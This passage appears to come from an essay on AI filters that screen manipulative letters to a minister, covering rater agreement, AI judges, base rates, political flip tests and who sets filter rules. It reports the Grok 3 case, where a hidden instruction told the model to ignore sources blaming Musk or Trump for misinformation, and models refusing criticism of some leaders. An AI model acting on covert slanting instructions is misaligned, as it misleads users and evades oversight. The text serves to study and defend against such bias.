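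Experience improves agreement somewhat. In *Visual Indicators to Increase the Detection of Linguistic Media Bias* (2026), three people marked biased words in statements from political news. All three marked 119 words, and two of the three marked another 97, which were then settled by discussion. The two most experienced reached an agreement of 0.61 on a similar scale. In one sentence about the Democrats and abortion, all three marked "Team Blue made a risky bet", but only two marked "curdling" as a description of the economy. Discussion produces a single answer, but that answer may reflect one person's persistence.

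### Whose labels the detector learns

Agreement also depends on which raters the developer hires. *Whose Gold?* (Jha, 2026) compared the choices that ordinary paid raters and experts made between pairs of AI answers. It used only the 2,885 comparisons on which the members of each group all agreed among themselves, so the results exclude the most doubtful cases. The two groups still gave different verdicts on 23.6% of these comparisons, including 9.2% on which they picked opposite winners. But both groups' labels produced the same ranking of the six AI models that had written the answers, so a developer who looked only at the ranking would have concluded that the choice of raters made no difference.

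These raters judged which answer was better, not which was manipulative, but there is no obvious reason to expect manipulation labels to be more consistent. Jha also found that three AI judges agreed with the ordinary raters about 4 to 7 percentage points more often than with the experts. An office told that a detector "agrees with humans 90% of the time" should ask whether those humans were experts or ordinary raters.

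For a political filter, the most important difference between raters is which side they are on. People may see more manipulation in messages they disagree with. Few studies test this directly, but several related findings make it plausible. *The Table of Media Bias Elements* (2026) cites a 2020 Gallup survey in which 69% of Americans worried about bias in the news other people get and only 29% about bias in their own. But partisans don't always disagree. Harrison (2025) describes a study by Andrew Hall of Stanford and two co-authors in which both Republicans and Democrats thought that popular AI models' answers on contentious topics leaned left.

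AI judges can be politically biased too. *Political Persuasion and Endorsement in Large Language Models* (2026) measured how strongly a model endorsed political messages when given a left-leaning, right-leaning or neutral persona. In tweets, name-calling, slogans, loaded language and appeals to fear were each associated with lower endorsement under the left-leaning and neutral personas, and with higher endorsement under the right-leaning one. The study measured endorsement, not whether the model noticed the tactics, and the tweets that used them may have leaned right. But the result is still a good reason not to tell a filter about the minister's politics.

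*Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (Phan, Kim and colleagues, 2026) summarises a result from Connor Huff and Caleb Lucas that is closer to detection. They found that AI models were more likely to call an invented incident terrorism if the attacker was Muslim or right-wing than if the attacker was Christian or left-wing.

An office can test its cues by comparing how opposing camps label the same messages. Suppose ten supporters of the plant and ten opponents label Message C, and nine supporters but only one opponent call it manipulative. Each camp is nearly unanimous, and hardly anyone found the letter hard to judge. Pooling the labels would hide this and make the letter look borderline, because ten of the twenty raters called it manipulative. If the camps split this way on most appeals to fear, the office's fear cue requires a viewpoint judgment. If they agree on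 nearly every invented deadline, the deadline cue doesn't require one.

This works only if the office hires raters from both camps and keeps each person's labels. Many datasets keep only the majority label. Jha tried to use two more collections of ratings but couldn't, because one no longer included the raters' identities and the other had no item rated by more than one person.

### Using a model as the judge

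Few offices could pay people to read every letter, so a language model applies the cues. Akbulut and colleagues gave a model the definitions and some examples, then tested it on replies chosen as clear cases and labelled by outside experts. It was right 94.8% of the time. It caught 93.8% of the cues, and 92.8% of its flags were correct.

They also built a harder test from replies that an earlier version of the judge had flagged, which included borderline cases but no obviously innocent ones. Measured against two human labellers, the new version was right 57.3% of the time. A filter would probably do better on ordinary mail, since most letters to a minister will be easier to judge than these replies, but 57.3% may be a fair guide to its accuracy on the letters that people argue about.

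Finally, experts labelled a small sample of the hard cases. Akbulut and colleagues compared the labels using Krippendorff's alpha, another statistic on which 0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement. The experts' agreement with the AI judge was 0.15, and with ordinary people it was −0.05, slightly worse than chance. The researchers take this as a sign that the judge identifies the cues more consistently than ordinary people do. They may be right, but 0.15 is far too low for an office to tell a sender that the experts would have supported the verdict.

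Stronger models will read letters better, and those of late 2026 are far more capable than most of the judges in these studies. This will help with letters whose tactics people recognise once someone points them out, but not with letters people disagree about because the label depends on how dangerous the plant is.

Showing the judge a more honest version of each reply for comparison may help more. Eshuijs and colleagues produced these versions by adjusting the inner workings of the model under test, then showed the judge both replies. With GPT-4.1 as the judge, the chance that it scored a manipulated reply above a plain one rose from about 0.89 to 0.95, averaged over nine kinds of manipulation, but the smallest judge did worse with the comparison than without it.

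A filter could draft a plainer version of a letter and compare the two, much as Klenk proposed, but it can't adjust the inner workings of whoever wrote the letter. When the researchers asked the model for an objective and honest reply instead of adjusting its inner workings, the improvement was smaller. The two camps would also still disagree about what a fair version of Message C should say.

### When most letters are innocent

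Developers usually test a detector on a set of examples of which a third or a half are manipulative. The share in real mail is probably much smaller, so a flag there is less likely to be correct than a flag in testing.

Suppose 10,000 letters arrive and 1% of them are manipulative. The detector catches 90% of those and wrongly flags 5% of the innocent ones.

1. Of the 100 manipulative letters, it flags 90.
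2. Of the 9,900 innocent letters, it flags 495.
3. It therefore flags 585 letters, and 90 ÷ 585 ≈ 15% of the flags are right.

About six in seven of the detector's flags fall on innocent senders, even though it sounds accurate. Google DeepMind's judge had similar error rates on its easy test. If its three published figures describe a single pool of examples, they imply that about 39% contained a cue and that the judge wrongly flagged just under 5% of the rest. With the same error rates, if only 1% of letters contained a cue, about 17% of its flags would be right, compared with 93% in the test.

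To make half the flags right in the first example, the developer would have to cut false alarms on innocent letters from 5% to about 0.9%, which usually means catching fewer manipulative letters too. If 20% of the letters were manipulative instead of 1%, about 82% of the original detector's flags would be right. An office can't tell how often its flags are right without knowing how common manipulation is in its mail, so it should have people read a random sample of letters, including ones the detector passed.

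The harm from a false alarm also depends on what the assistant does next. If it adds a note that the letter contains a threat, a reader can check the note in a few seconds. If it holds flagged letters back, nobody reads what 495 innocent people wrote to their minister.

### One detector and two camps

The conflict between neutrality in application and neutrality in effect remains when a detector makes mistakes. Suppose each of two camps sends 1,000 letters, of which 20% are manipulative in the first camp and 10% in the second. For both camps, the detector catches 90% of manipulative letters and wrongly flags 5% of innocent ones.

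| | First camp | Second camp |
|---|---|---|
| Manipulative letters | 200 | 100 |
| Correctly flagged | 180 | 90 |
| Innocent letters | 800 | 900 |
| Wrongly flagged | 40 | 45 |
| Total flagged | 220 | 135 |

The detector treats both camps alike but flags 63% more letters from the first than from the second. The office could equalise the totals only by treating the camps differently, as with a quota of flags. For example, to raise the second camp's total to 220 flags without catching any more manipulation, the detector would have to flag 130 innocent letters instead of 45.

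The first camp will complain about its 220 flags, but the second also has grounds to complain, because a third of its flags are wrong, compared with 18% of the first camp's. An innocent writer in either camp has a 5% chance of being flagged, but a reader has more reason to doubt a flag on a letter from the second camp. This difference will remain as long as the camps manipulate at different rates and the detector's error rates stay the same.

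Totals can't reveal bias either. Suppose both camps send 100 manipulative letters, and the detector wrongly flags 14.4% of innocent letters from the first camp and 5% from the second. It will again flag 220 and 135. The office sees the same totals whether the detector is fair or biased. Unequal suspensions for sharing misinformation pose the same problem. To tell whether the detector is biased, the office has to measure error rates separately for each camp or run a flip test.

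### Flip tests of AI models

AI companies have built large-scale flip tests to examine what their models write rather than what they flag. Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) describes one that uses 1,350 pairs of requests on 150 topics. Each pair asks for the same kind of help from opposite political positions, such as an essay supporting the Democrats' healthcare policy and one supporting the Republicans'. An AI grader checks whether the two replies show similar depth, engagement and strength of evidence. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97% for even-handedness, Grok 4 96%, Claude Opus 4.1 95%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 94%, GPT-5 89% and Llama 4 66%.

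Claude Sonnet 4.5 did the grading, so Anthropic repeated part of the test with other graders. GPT-5 agreed with Sonnet 4.5 on 92% of pairs and another Claude model agreed on 94%, compared with 85% in a similar exercise with human graders. But graders can interpret the same instructions differently. According to Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude*, GPT-5 sometimes passed pairs that Sonnet 4.5 failed, in which one side got a real answer and the other got only a remark that the issue was complex. This happened mostly with Llama 4's replies, so Llama 4's low score depends partly on which model graded them.

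OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) uses about 500 questions, five on each of 100 topics, with wording that ranges from angry and liberal to angry and conservative. An AI grader scores each reply for five faults, including dismissing the user's view, stating political opinions as the model's own, and covering only one side. Scores run from 0 to 1, and lower scores mean less bias. GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower than their predecessors.

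The grader marks each reply against a standard rather than against the reply to the opposing question, so this isn't strictly a flip test. The standard comes from OpenAI's published rules for how its models should behave, and OpenAI wrote sample answers to illustrate it. If those rules lean one way, a model that follows them perfectly will still look unbiased. The liberal and conservative versions of a question also aren't exact mirror images. OpenAI found that angry liberal questions made its models' replies more biased than angry conservative ones did, but the cause could be in the models or in the questions. The liberal version of one question includes the claim that children are dying at the border, while the conservative version includes the claim that the country is being invaded. People would disagree about whether those claims are equally provocative.

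Phan and colleagues at the Center for AI Safety developed the successor closest to a test for manipulation. They use 50 pairs of topics, such as gun control and Second Amendment rights, and ask an AI model to both praise and criticise each topic. A grader compares the two replies for 38 techniques, including cherry-picking, loaded wording and demanding more proof from one side. In one example, GPT-5.5 gave a sweeping criticism of Christianity but declined to write a blanket attack on Islam and offered narrower criticisms instead.

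Scores depended heavily on the choice of test. GPT-5.5 scored 90% on Anthropic's pairs but 38% for consistent framing on Phan and colleagues' test, and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 91% and 41%. The first test mostly measures whether a model helps both sides, and the second measures whether it describes them in the same way. Both sets of scores can be accurate, but saying that a model passed a flip test means little without saying what the test compared.

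### Running a flip test on the minister's filter

To test the filter, the office could take 400 real letters and have a tester write a matching letter for each, with the same length, tone, tactics and quality of evidence. The office would then run the filter on all 800 letters separately, in random order.

Suppose the filter gives both letters the same verdict in 340 pairs. In the other 60, it flags only the letter for closure 45 times and only the letter for keeping the plant open 15 times. A fair filter would split those 60 roughly like coin tosses, about 30 to 30, with a standard deviation of √60 ÷ 2 ≈ 3.9. A count of 45 is almost four standard deviations above 30, so the filter is very probably biased against closure. A split of 32 to 28 would show only that the filter is inconsistent.

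Some inconsistency is normal, and the tester should measure it first by changing something irrelevant. Jha asked an AI judge the same questions twice, changing only the required answer format, and it gave the same verdict 47% of the time. When Jha swapped the order of the two answers being compared, three judges reversed their preference in 24% to 45% of cases. If a filter's verdicts change that often when only a letter's layout changes, the office should expect some twins to get different verdicts too.

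A filter that flags every letter, or none, will also pass the flip test, because it treats both letters in each pair alike. Phan and colleagues faced this problem with models that responded to every political request with the same evasive caution. These models looked balanced but were little use, so the researchers added a separate score for helpfulness. The equivalent for a filter is to report its error rates alongside the flip test results.

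All these tests cover one message or reply at a time. To notice gradual recruitment, an assistant must follow a whole correspondence, and testing it for bias then requires matched pairs of entire conversations, which are much harder to create.

### What a flip test misses when the labels are slanted

Before a flip test, somebody has to decide that the letters in each pair match. If the people who decide share the filter's bias, the test can pass a biased filter. This could happen without anyone intending it:

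1. The office hires raters who mostly think the plant is safe.
2. They label Message C manipulative because it exaggerates the danger, and pass its twin about a hospital without power because they think blackouts are a real threat.
3. The detector learns to do the same, and scores well for accuracy because the office measures accuracy against those labels.
4. The tester proposes Message C and its twin as a pair, and asks the raters whether the two letters are equally manipulative.
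5. They say no, so the tester throws out the pair as badly matched.
6. The filter passes on the pairs that remain.

Phan and colleagues acknowledge a similar risk in their method for training models to be more consistent. An AI model writes one left-leaning and one right-leaning answer on each topic, and the training gives the highest reward to replies midway between them. The method raised one small model's score for consistent framing from 21% to 62%. But if the left-leaning samples are mild and the right-leaning ones extreme, the midpoint is right of centre, and the model learns to treat that position as balanced. The researchers checked for this by comparing samples from several AI models, but they haven't yet tried samples that people wrote and labelled.

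A slanted list of cues is even harder to catch. If the list includes questioning institutions, the filter will flag both a letter that questions the regulator and its twin that questions the regulator's critics. The filter then passes the test, even though almost all the questioning in real mail comes from one side. The tester will notice the slant only by also counting how many flags each cue produces on real letters.

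Raters from both camps can prevent much of this if they check the paired letters as well as the labels. When they can't agree that two letters match, the tester should keep the pair and report it separately, because the filter is most likely to be biased on those letters.

For some cues, the tester doesn't need raters. The tester takes ordinary letters from each camp, adds an invented deadline or a false claim to be from the regulator to half of them, and sees which ones the filter flags. Since the tester added the tactics, there is no dispute about which letters contain them, and the tester can calculate the filter's error rates for each camp. This method doesn't work for excessive fear, because the tester would first have to decide how much fear the plant deserves.

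## Deciding who sets the rule and what the filter may do

Somebody has to decide how much fear of the plant is warranted, or that the filter won't judge fear at all. Somebody also has to choose the cues, list the permitted threats, hire the raters and say what happens to a flagged letter. The minister's office could leave these choices to the company that built the AI model, the government, people from both camps, or the minister. All four already set rules of this kind somewhere, so there is some evidence of how each does it.

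### Developers

Most filters will run on a model from one of a few large companies, and some of these companies have published rules about manipulation. OpenAI's Model Spec (2025) forbids the company's models from producing content designed to manipulate the political views of particular people or demographic groups. Neither users nor companies that build on the models can turn this rule off. A model may write a persuasive speech for a candidate, but it should refuse to write a letter that plays on a neighbour's insecurities to turn him against the mayor, or posts that use young Britons' money worries to stir up anger at the government. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* list updates to the Model Spec in December 2025 and August 2026, but mention no change to this rule.

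The rule's wording is neutral because it applies to any topic. But it treats tailoring a message to someone as manipulation. In one of OpenAI's examples, a 41-year-old father who is leaning towards a candidate asks the model to change his mind. The approved reply declines to tailor its persuasion to him and offers general arguments instead, although he asked to be persuaded and nobody is tricking him. Applied the same way, the rule might stop a resident from getting help with a letter to the energy minister, who is also a particular person with political views. The rule couldn't be used to filter the minister's inbox, because every letter there targets the minister.

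OpenAI's other rules apply more directly to an assistant that summarises letters. The model must not pursue its own agenda by hiding relevant facts or leaving out viewpoints. By default, it should also give each side of a dispute attention in proportion to how widely people accept it and how much evidence supports it. Acceptance and evidence can conflict, as they do for Message D, which has good sources but hardly any supporters. An assistant would give it a line if it went by acceptance, but might give it a paragraph if it went by evidence.

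Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) relies more on the model's judgment. Claude may appeal to emotion or self-interest only where the appeal is accurate and relevant, and may not exploit psychological weaknesses. A business that builds on Claude can't instruct it to manipulate users against their interests, for example with false urgency. Requiring relevance doesn't settle the dispute over whether dread of radiation is relevant to the plant. Anthropic's rule of thumb is more useful: if Claude is influencing someone in a way it wouldn't be willing to disclose, something has probably gone wrong. The minister can apply that test to the assistant by asking to see its instructions, though the assistant can't apply it to a stranger's letter.

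Publishing a rule doesn't guarantee that a model follows it. *SpecEval* (2025) audited 16 models from six developers against written rules of this kind. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 complied 79% of the time on average, but did worse on avoiding political manipulation. Companies have since retired or replaced many of those models, and OpenAI now publishes its own tests. Guo and Wolfe describe these in *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (2026). OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) reports broad improvement over time. It also rightly points out that publishing the rule is useful even when models break it, because outsiders can then tell whether odd behaviour is a mistake or a policy.

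Outsiders have less say over what the policy is. Anyone at OpenAI can propose a change to the Model Spec, and staff from several departments approve the final text. The company collects public comments, but the public has no vote. In *Professor Yuval Shany discusses Claude's new constitution in latest article*, the international lawyer Yuval Shany argues that Anthropic's constitution has gaps too. It mentions more specific company guidelines without explaining where they come from, and leaves open what happens when Claude's loyalty to Anthropic conflicts with its commitment to a trustworthy information environment.

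A developer can easily tilt a model. In February 2025, just after Elon Musk's company xAI released Grok 3, users asked the model who spread the most misinformation and found an instruction to ignore all sources saying that Musk or Donald Trump did. Igor Babuschkin, one of xAI's founders, said that an employee had added the line without approval, and the company removed it. The instruction named two people, so even its wording wasn't neutral. A filter with the same instruction would have discarded accurate criticism of two powerful men, and its output wouldn't have shown why.

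Users caught the line because they could get Grok to display its instructions. Many products don't allow that. OpenAI tells its models to keep such instructions private by default, partly because businesses want to protect theirs. It has promised never to use hidden instructions to intentionally compromise ChatGPT's objectivity, but it only encourages businesses that build products on its models to make the same promise. A minister's office would probably buy its filter from one of those businesses, so it would need to get the promise written into its contract.

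### Governments

The European Union has banned some manipulation by AI outright. Article 5(1)(a) of its AI Act, which has applied since February 2025, covers cases that meet all of these conditions:

1. An AI system uses subliminal techniques, or purposefully manipulative or deceptive ones.
2. The aim or the effect is to distort someone's behaviour materially by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision.
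3. The person therefore takes a decision they wouldn't otherwise have taken.
4. The decision causes significant harm to that person or to others, or is reasonably likely to.

The second condition mentions effects as well as aims, so it can cover distortion that nobody intended, such as when software learns by trial and error to open every letter with a story about a dying child. The third condition compares the person's decision with what they would have done without the influence, which is easier to estimate than what they would conclude after ideal reflection.

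The fourth condition keeps the law out of most political arguments. Nobody disputes the harm when a chatbot frightens a pensioner into sending their savings to a stranger. But if a program frightens the minister into closing the plant, the plant's opponents will say the closure was good for the country. A regulator who wanted to prosecute would first have to decide whether the plant should have stayed open. That is probably a reason to keep the threshold high for a criminal or regulatory ban, but it means the minister's office can't rely on the article's wording to filter letters about nuclear power.

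The European Commission's 2025 guidelines on the ban treat persuasion as lawful if it is open about its aims, gives relevant and accurate information, and leaves people free to choose. Lawful persuasion may still appeal to emotion. Message C could meet these conditions, but Message B is less certain to because of what it leaves out. The ban wouldn't apply to either message anyway if people had written it without AI. But the minister's own filter is an AI system, so the ban could apply if it manipulated the minister.

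The United States has targeted slanted models rather than manipulation. In July 2025 President Trump signed an order titled "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", which covers the language models that federal agencies buy. Those models must be truthful and ideologically neutral, and developers may not deliberately build in partisan judgments unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. A company can meet the neutrality requirement by disclosing the model's instructions, specifications or test results. In December 2025 the White House budget office told agencies how to write these principles into contracts.

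People of any politics could support the order's disclosure rule. The rest of the order is harder to apply evenly, because its example of the dogma that models must avoid is diversity, equity and inclusion, and it gives no example from the right. An official could still enforce it against a model that leaned right.

A year later the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces American consumer law, proposed to go further. According to PYMNTS's *FTC Seeks Comments On Alleged Political Bias in AI Chatbots* (2026), its draft statement argued that consumers expect AI systems to aim for accurate answers, so a company that secretly distorts those answers for ideological reasons may be deceiving its customers. The draft warned that this would be true even if the company was trying to comply with a state law, and singled out Colorado's law against discrimination by AI. The FTC took comments until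 31 July 2026 but did not say whether or when it would adopt a final statement.

The proposal shares the order's strength. Grok's instruction about Musk and Trump would have broken a rule against *undisclosed* slant, and anybody could have confirmed the breach by reading the instruction. But the FTC would also have to decide which answers are distorted. Colorado's legislators presumably thought they were preventing unfair outcomes, not requiring false answers. When a regulator and a state disagree about whether a correction removes a bias or adds one, the regulator has to make a viewpoint judgment to settle it.

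Governments can also shape a filter without writing a rule for it. ABC News' *AI chatbots at risk of spreading govt restrictions on online speech* (2026) describes a test of ten commercial models by the Oversight Board, a partly independent body that reviews Meta's content decisions. The board made seven kinds of request, such as asking for a critical pamphlet or a limerick about a leader. For a user in Australia, the models were much more likely to criticise the authorities in places such as Chile, Japan and the UK than in places such as China, Saudi Arabia and Thailand, where the law restricts such criticism. Claude would write a pamphlet against Trump or King Charles III, but not one against the king of Thailand.

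The Board couldn't determine the cause, but suggested biases in the training data or companies weighing their legal risks. A separate study in *Nature* supports the training-data explanation for some models. ChatGPT said China isn't generally considered a democracy when asked in English, but said it depends on the definition when asked in Chinese. The researchers found no evidence that governments had set out to influence chatbots.

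Both studies tested what models write, so they don't show that a filter would flag an exile's letter about the Saudi crown prince more readily than a letter about a British minister. An office can find out with a flip test. If the filter fails, the office will be applying a foreign government's restrictions, though nobody in either country decided that it should.

A home government has a more obvious conflict of interest. Its policy is to keep the nuclear plant open. If the prime minister's staff write the rule for every minister's inbox, they choose which criticism of their own policy reaches the people who could change it.

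### People who usually disagree

X's Community Notes takes the decision away from any one company or government by requiring agreement between people who normally disagree. X publishes the method. Raters mark each proposed note as helpful (1), somewhat helpful (0.5) or not helpful (0), and software then looks for the numbers that best predict those ratings with this formula:

predicted rating = μ + i(rater) + i(note) + f(rater) × f(note)

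Here μ is the general level of all ratings, and i(rater) is how generous a particular rater is. The two f numbers represent viewpoint. The software infers them from the ratings, without being told how anyone votes, so people who tend to like the same notes get similar values of f. When a rater's f and a note's f have the same sign, the formula predicts a higher rating, because the note suits the rater's politics. The remaining term, i(note), is how helpful raters find the note whatever their viewpoint. In the basic version, X displays a note once i(note) reaches about 0.40.

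Suppose the plant's supporters have f = 1, its opponents have f = −1, every rater is equally generous, and μ is 0.2. Two people propose notes on Message A:

| Proposed note | Supporters' rating | Opponents' rating | i(note) | f(note) | Displayed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "The accident register records no deaths" | 1 | 1 | 0.8 | 0 | Yes |
| "This letter is scaremongering" | 1 | 0 | 0.3 | 0.5 | No |

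For the second note, the formula predicts 0.2 + 0.3 + 0.5 = 1 for supporters and 0.2 + 0.3 − 0.5 = 0 for opponents, which fits the ratings exactly. The fit is just as good if 90 supporters and only 10 opponents take part. A simple vote would then display the note with 90% approval, but its i(note) would still be 0.3. A camp therefore can't win by recruiting more raters of its own. (X's software also penalises large values, and penalises large i values more than large f values, so that it attributes a rating to viewpoint when it can. That lowers the scores in practice.)

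The drawback is that most notes never appear. In the study of posts by Republicans and Democrats, only about 9% of the proposed notes qualified. Some of the rest were presumably bad or had too few ratings. But the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, examined 283 misleading posts about the 2024 US election that each had a proposed note it judged accurate, and found that X displayed no note on 74% of them. A reader who takes the absence of a note as a sign that a post is accurate will often be wrong.

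The method would also leave out people who belong to neither camp. Supporters and opponents of the plant might agree that Message D is absurd, and a note saying so would pass easily, even though the message's only fault is that neither camp likes its conclusion. A third group needs either its own seats on the panel or a rule that limits notes to checkable matters. The result also depends on which disputes the software uses to learn people's viewpoints. If it uses general political disputes, it may find that left and right agree on a note that the plant's supporters wrote, because support for nuclear power doesn't always follow party lines.

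The office can't show a constituent's private letter to thousands of raters. *Design Sketches* (2025), from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the effects of advanced AI, suggests how software could replace some of the raters. In its sketch, AI systems would write notes of this kind across the whole internet, and classifiers would predict which ones a large consensus of readers would find helpful, with real readers' reactions as a check. It estimates a cost of one to ten cents for a tweet-length post. But the predictions can only be as reliable as the ratings behind them, and X's raters have seldom judged letters to ministers.

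The minister's office would probably do better to seek cross-party agreement earlier, by asking people from both camps to approve the permitted threats, the topic list and the standard notes before any letters arrive. They would meet once and wouldn't have to read private mail, and anything they couldn't agree on would stay out of the rule.

### The person the filter protects

The minister could write the rule. The minister reads the letters and makes the decision, so has more right than anyone else to choose whether the filter warns about appeals to fear. This also answers much of the worry about censorship, because the minister can drop the rule. Under OpenAI's system, users can already change defaults such as objectivity, but only by an explicit instruction, so that the model's factual stance doesn't drift unnoticed over a long conversation. A filter needs the same protection, or a correspondent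 could gradually loosen its rule over a series of friendly messages.

An explicit instruction doesn't help if somebody has already manipulated the person who gives it. By the third month, the young man whose new friends want him to sabotage the plant might tell his assistant to hold back his sister's messages because she "doesn't understand", and to stop labelling the group's. The assistant would be obeying its principal, and nobody would have hacked anything.

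Fixing the rule in advance would stop him, since the version he wrote in the first month would still apply. It would also stop a minister from correcting a real fault in the rule, such as a list of threats that permits strikes and forbids blockades. A rule that can never be changed preserves whatever the principal believed when they wrote it. Carroll and colleagues found the same defect in letting a person's earlier self judge everything.

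A delay is better than a lock. Suppose changes that let the principal see more take effect at once, while changes that hide messages or remove warnings take effect after two weeks, with a reminder on the last day. The young man's sister would get two more weeks to reach him. The assistant can apply this rule without a view on nuclear power or the group, because it only has to know whether a change would show the principal more or less. A group willing to wait will still get what it wants, so the delay mainly helps against pressure and sudden enthusiasm. If the young man was willing to give up some privacy, he could also name a trusted person for the assistant to tell about changes that would show him less.

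Competition between filters limits what any one rule-setter can do, because people can leave a bad filter, but it isn't enough on its own. OpenAI relies on similar reasoning when it gives businesses wide freedom, trusting that those with overly restrictive products will lose customers. Competition works less well for filters than for most products, because customers won't notice that a letter is missing if they never knew it existed. They may also prefer a filter that flatters them. People rated the more worrying conversations with Claude better than average, and a filter that flagged only the other side's letters would probably be popular too. Many competing filters will also run on the same few models and share their tendencies. Forethought also warns, in discussing ratings of public figures, that people who get bad ratings have a motive to discredit the rater or launch a rival one.

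The minister could get more from competition by running two filters at once, one that the plant's supporters trust and one that its opponents trust. The assistant reports any passage that either filter flags and, if only one flags it, names that filter. The minister then learns from disagreements that a single filter would not reveal.

These options can be combined, because the rule has separable parts. A law can ban the worst conduct, such as fraud by chatbot. People from both camps can approve the cues, the developer can publish its instructions and test results, and the minister can decide what happens to a flagged letter. A principal has the strongest claim to make that last decision and the most to lose from getting it wrong.

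### Blocking, labelling, explaining and asking

The assistant can hold back a suspect letter, label it, explain what it noticed, or ask the minister a question. Since detectors will keep making mistakes, the office should compare these options by what happens when the letter is legitimate.

| Response | What an innocent letter's flag costs the minister | How the minister could discover the mistake |
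|---|---|---|
| Block | The whole letter | Only by searching the withheld mail |
| Label it "manipulative" | Unjustified suspicion of everything in it | By rereading the letter with no hint of what to look for |
| Explain which passage does what | A few seconds, and perhaps some suspicion | By comparing the explanation with the passage |
| Ask ("Do you want the accident rates too?") | A few seconds | By noticing that the question doesn't fit the letter |

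The detector in the earlier example flagged 90 manipulative letters and 495 innocent ones. If the office blocks them all, it loses 5.5 innocent letters for every manipulative one it stops. Blocking is worthwhile only if reading a manipulative letter does more than 5.5 times as much harm as missing an innocent one. That may be true of a message that impersonates the minister's bank, but it seems unlikely for a frightening letter about a power station, which the minister will weigh against nineteen others.

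Now suppose that the assistant explains instead, that an explanation on an innocent letter does a tenth as much harm as losing the letter, and that an explanation on a manipulative letter removes 78% of its effect. The explanations then do as much harm as losing 49.5 innocent letters (495 × 0.1) and prevent as much harm as about 70 manipulative letters would do (90 × 0.78). Explaining therefore does more good than harm if a manipulative letter does more than about 0.7 times as much harm as a lost innocent one. The tenth is a guess, but the 78% comes from a test by Smith and colleagues, in which the DISARM interface reduced a harmful AI adviser's effect on people's beliefs by that much.

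DISARM mostly explains the tactics it detects. After the adviser's third reply, it shows a notice that the chatbot could be manipulative and puts a small tag under each reply that used a tactic. Clicking a tag highlights the phrase, names the tactic, and shows a sentence on how it may be influencing the user, along with the hidden aim it may serve. An earlier version also kept a detailed panel open beside the conversation. The twelve people who tried it found the panel overwhelming and rarely used it, so the researchers replaced it with a short summary styled like a nutrition label.

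The effect on belief was large for this kind of intervention, at about 0.50 standard deviations, compared with 0.35 to 0.43 in a 2010 review of experiments that warned people or trained them to resist persuasion. Participants with DISARM also rated the advice as more biased (5.55 against 4.30 on a seven-point scale) and trusted the adviser's intentions less (3.51 against 5.02). Their willingness to act on the advice fell less than their opinion of the adviser's ethics, so people can evidently think an adviser is dishonest and still plan to follow some of its advice.

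The experiment is a poor guide to what happens when a filter makes mistakes, for two reasons. First, the tags were nearly always right because they came from the adviser's own plan, which a filter for real mail would not have. When Smith and colleagues tried to find the tactics from the text alone, two of them agreed only moderately on 100 replies (a kappa of 0.35 to 0.49), and an AI classifier barely agreed with them (0.01 to 0.11). Second, every adviser was manipulative, so the experiment didn't test what DISARM does to an honest one. The earlier experiment with AI wardens included honest advisers, and its warnings made people's decisions worse.

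Suspicion can also spread from one source to others. Trust in AI assistants in general had fallen in both groups by the end of the study, after the researchers revealed the deception. The belief that such assistants have their users' interests at heart fell further among those who had used DISARM. Similarly, a minister who read many notes about guilt and fear might begin to see every constituent as a lobbyist.

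Even when given accurate explanations, people didn't push back much. They just continued the conversation in 40.5% of their messages and challenged the adviser's motives in fewer than 5%. Those who argued with its claims or expressed doubt tended to change their beliefs less, although they may have been harder to persuade from the start. Smith and colleagues suggest that an interface could help people ask for evidence or for the other side of the argument. That is a reason to combine an explanation with a question. Beside Message C, the assistant might note that the accident took place at a different type of reactor and offer the safety record of the type under discussion. It would make the same offer about hospital power supplies beside the twin.

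If the assistant asks a question with every letter, people learn to click the questions away. The office could have it ask once about each kind of passage and remember the answer. The office should also test the wording, because a question like "Do you want the facts before you read this?" acts as a warning.

Forethought's sketch of "rhetoric highlighting" would take explanation as far as it can go. An AI layer would sit over everything a person reads and do the following:

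1. split the text into its explicit and implied claims;
2. look up the works it cites and other background;
3. run classifiers for problems such as selective quotation, insinuation, loaded language and buried assumptions;
4. estimate how serious each problem is;
5. choose which ones are worth showing.

The reader would see light underlining with a one-line explanation, could click for the evidence, and could hide whole categories. Forethought says the first users will likely include staff who evaluate briefings and public comments, so the minister's office is close to the intended customer. Nobody has yet tested the full design on readers.

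To estimate the cost, Forethought assumes 30 pages an hour, 20 sentences a page, and five calls to a model per sentence at 1,000 tokens each (a token is a word or part of one). An hour's reading would therefore use 3 million tokens, which would cost between one dollar and hundreds of dollars at late-2025 prices. Five hundred two-page letters would use 100 million tokens and cost at least $33, perhaps thousands. A government making a decision about a power station could afford either amount.

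The more serious problem is in the last two steps. Both camps can check whether a cited study says what a letter claims, and a wrong answer wastes a minute of the minister's time, but whether an assumption is buried depends on what the reader already takes for granted. By choosing the most serious problems, the software also decides which letters look worst. If it ranks exaggerated danger as more serious than exaggerated cost, letters for closure will have more underlining, even if every underlined phrase deserves it. The office could avoid much of this by showing every citation error and leaving the categories about tone switched off unless the minister asks for them.

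Forethought would also let writers run the tool on their own drafts. An honest resident who learns that a quotation is inaccurate can correct it before the minister sees it, so a wrong verdict does not harm the minister. A lobbying firm could use the same tool to rewrite a misleading letter until it flags nothing. This is less of a drawback for checks on citations than for checks on tone, because the firm can pass a citation check only by citing accurately.

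### Teaching people to spot the techniques

The minister might not need a filter if people can learn to recognise manipulation themselves. Psychologists call the usual method of teaching this inoculation. They show people a weakened example of a manipulative technique, explain how it works, and expect them to resist it better afterwards.

In 2022 Jon Roozenbeek and colleagues published tests in *Science Advances* of five short videos on emotional language, incoherent arguments, false choices between two options, scapegoating and personal attacks. The researchers used examples from popular culture, such as a *Star Wars* character's claim that anyone who isn't with him is his enemy, so that viewers of any politics could accept the lesson. In six randomised experiments with 6,464 people, those who watched a video became better at recognising the technique it covered. The researchers then ran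 two of the videos as advertisements on YouTube and asked about 22,000 users one test question. Those who had seen an advertisement were about 5 percentage points more likely to answer correctly.

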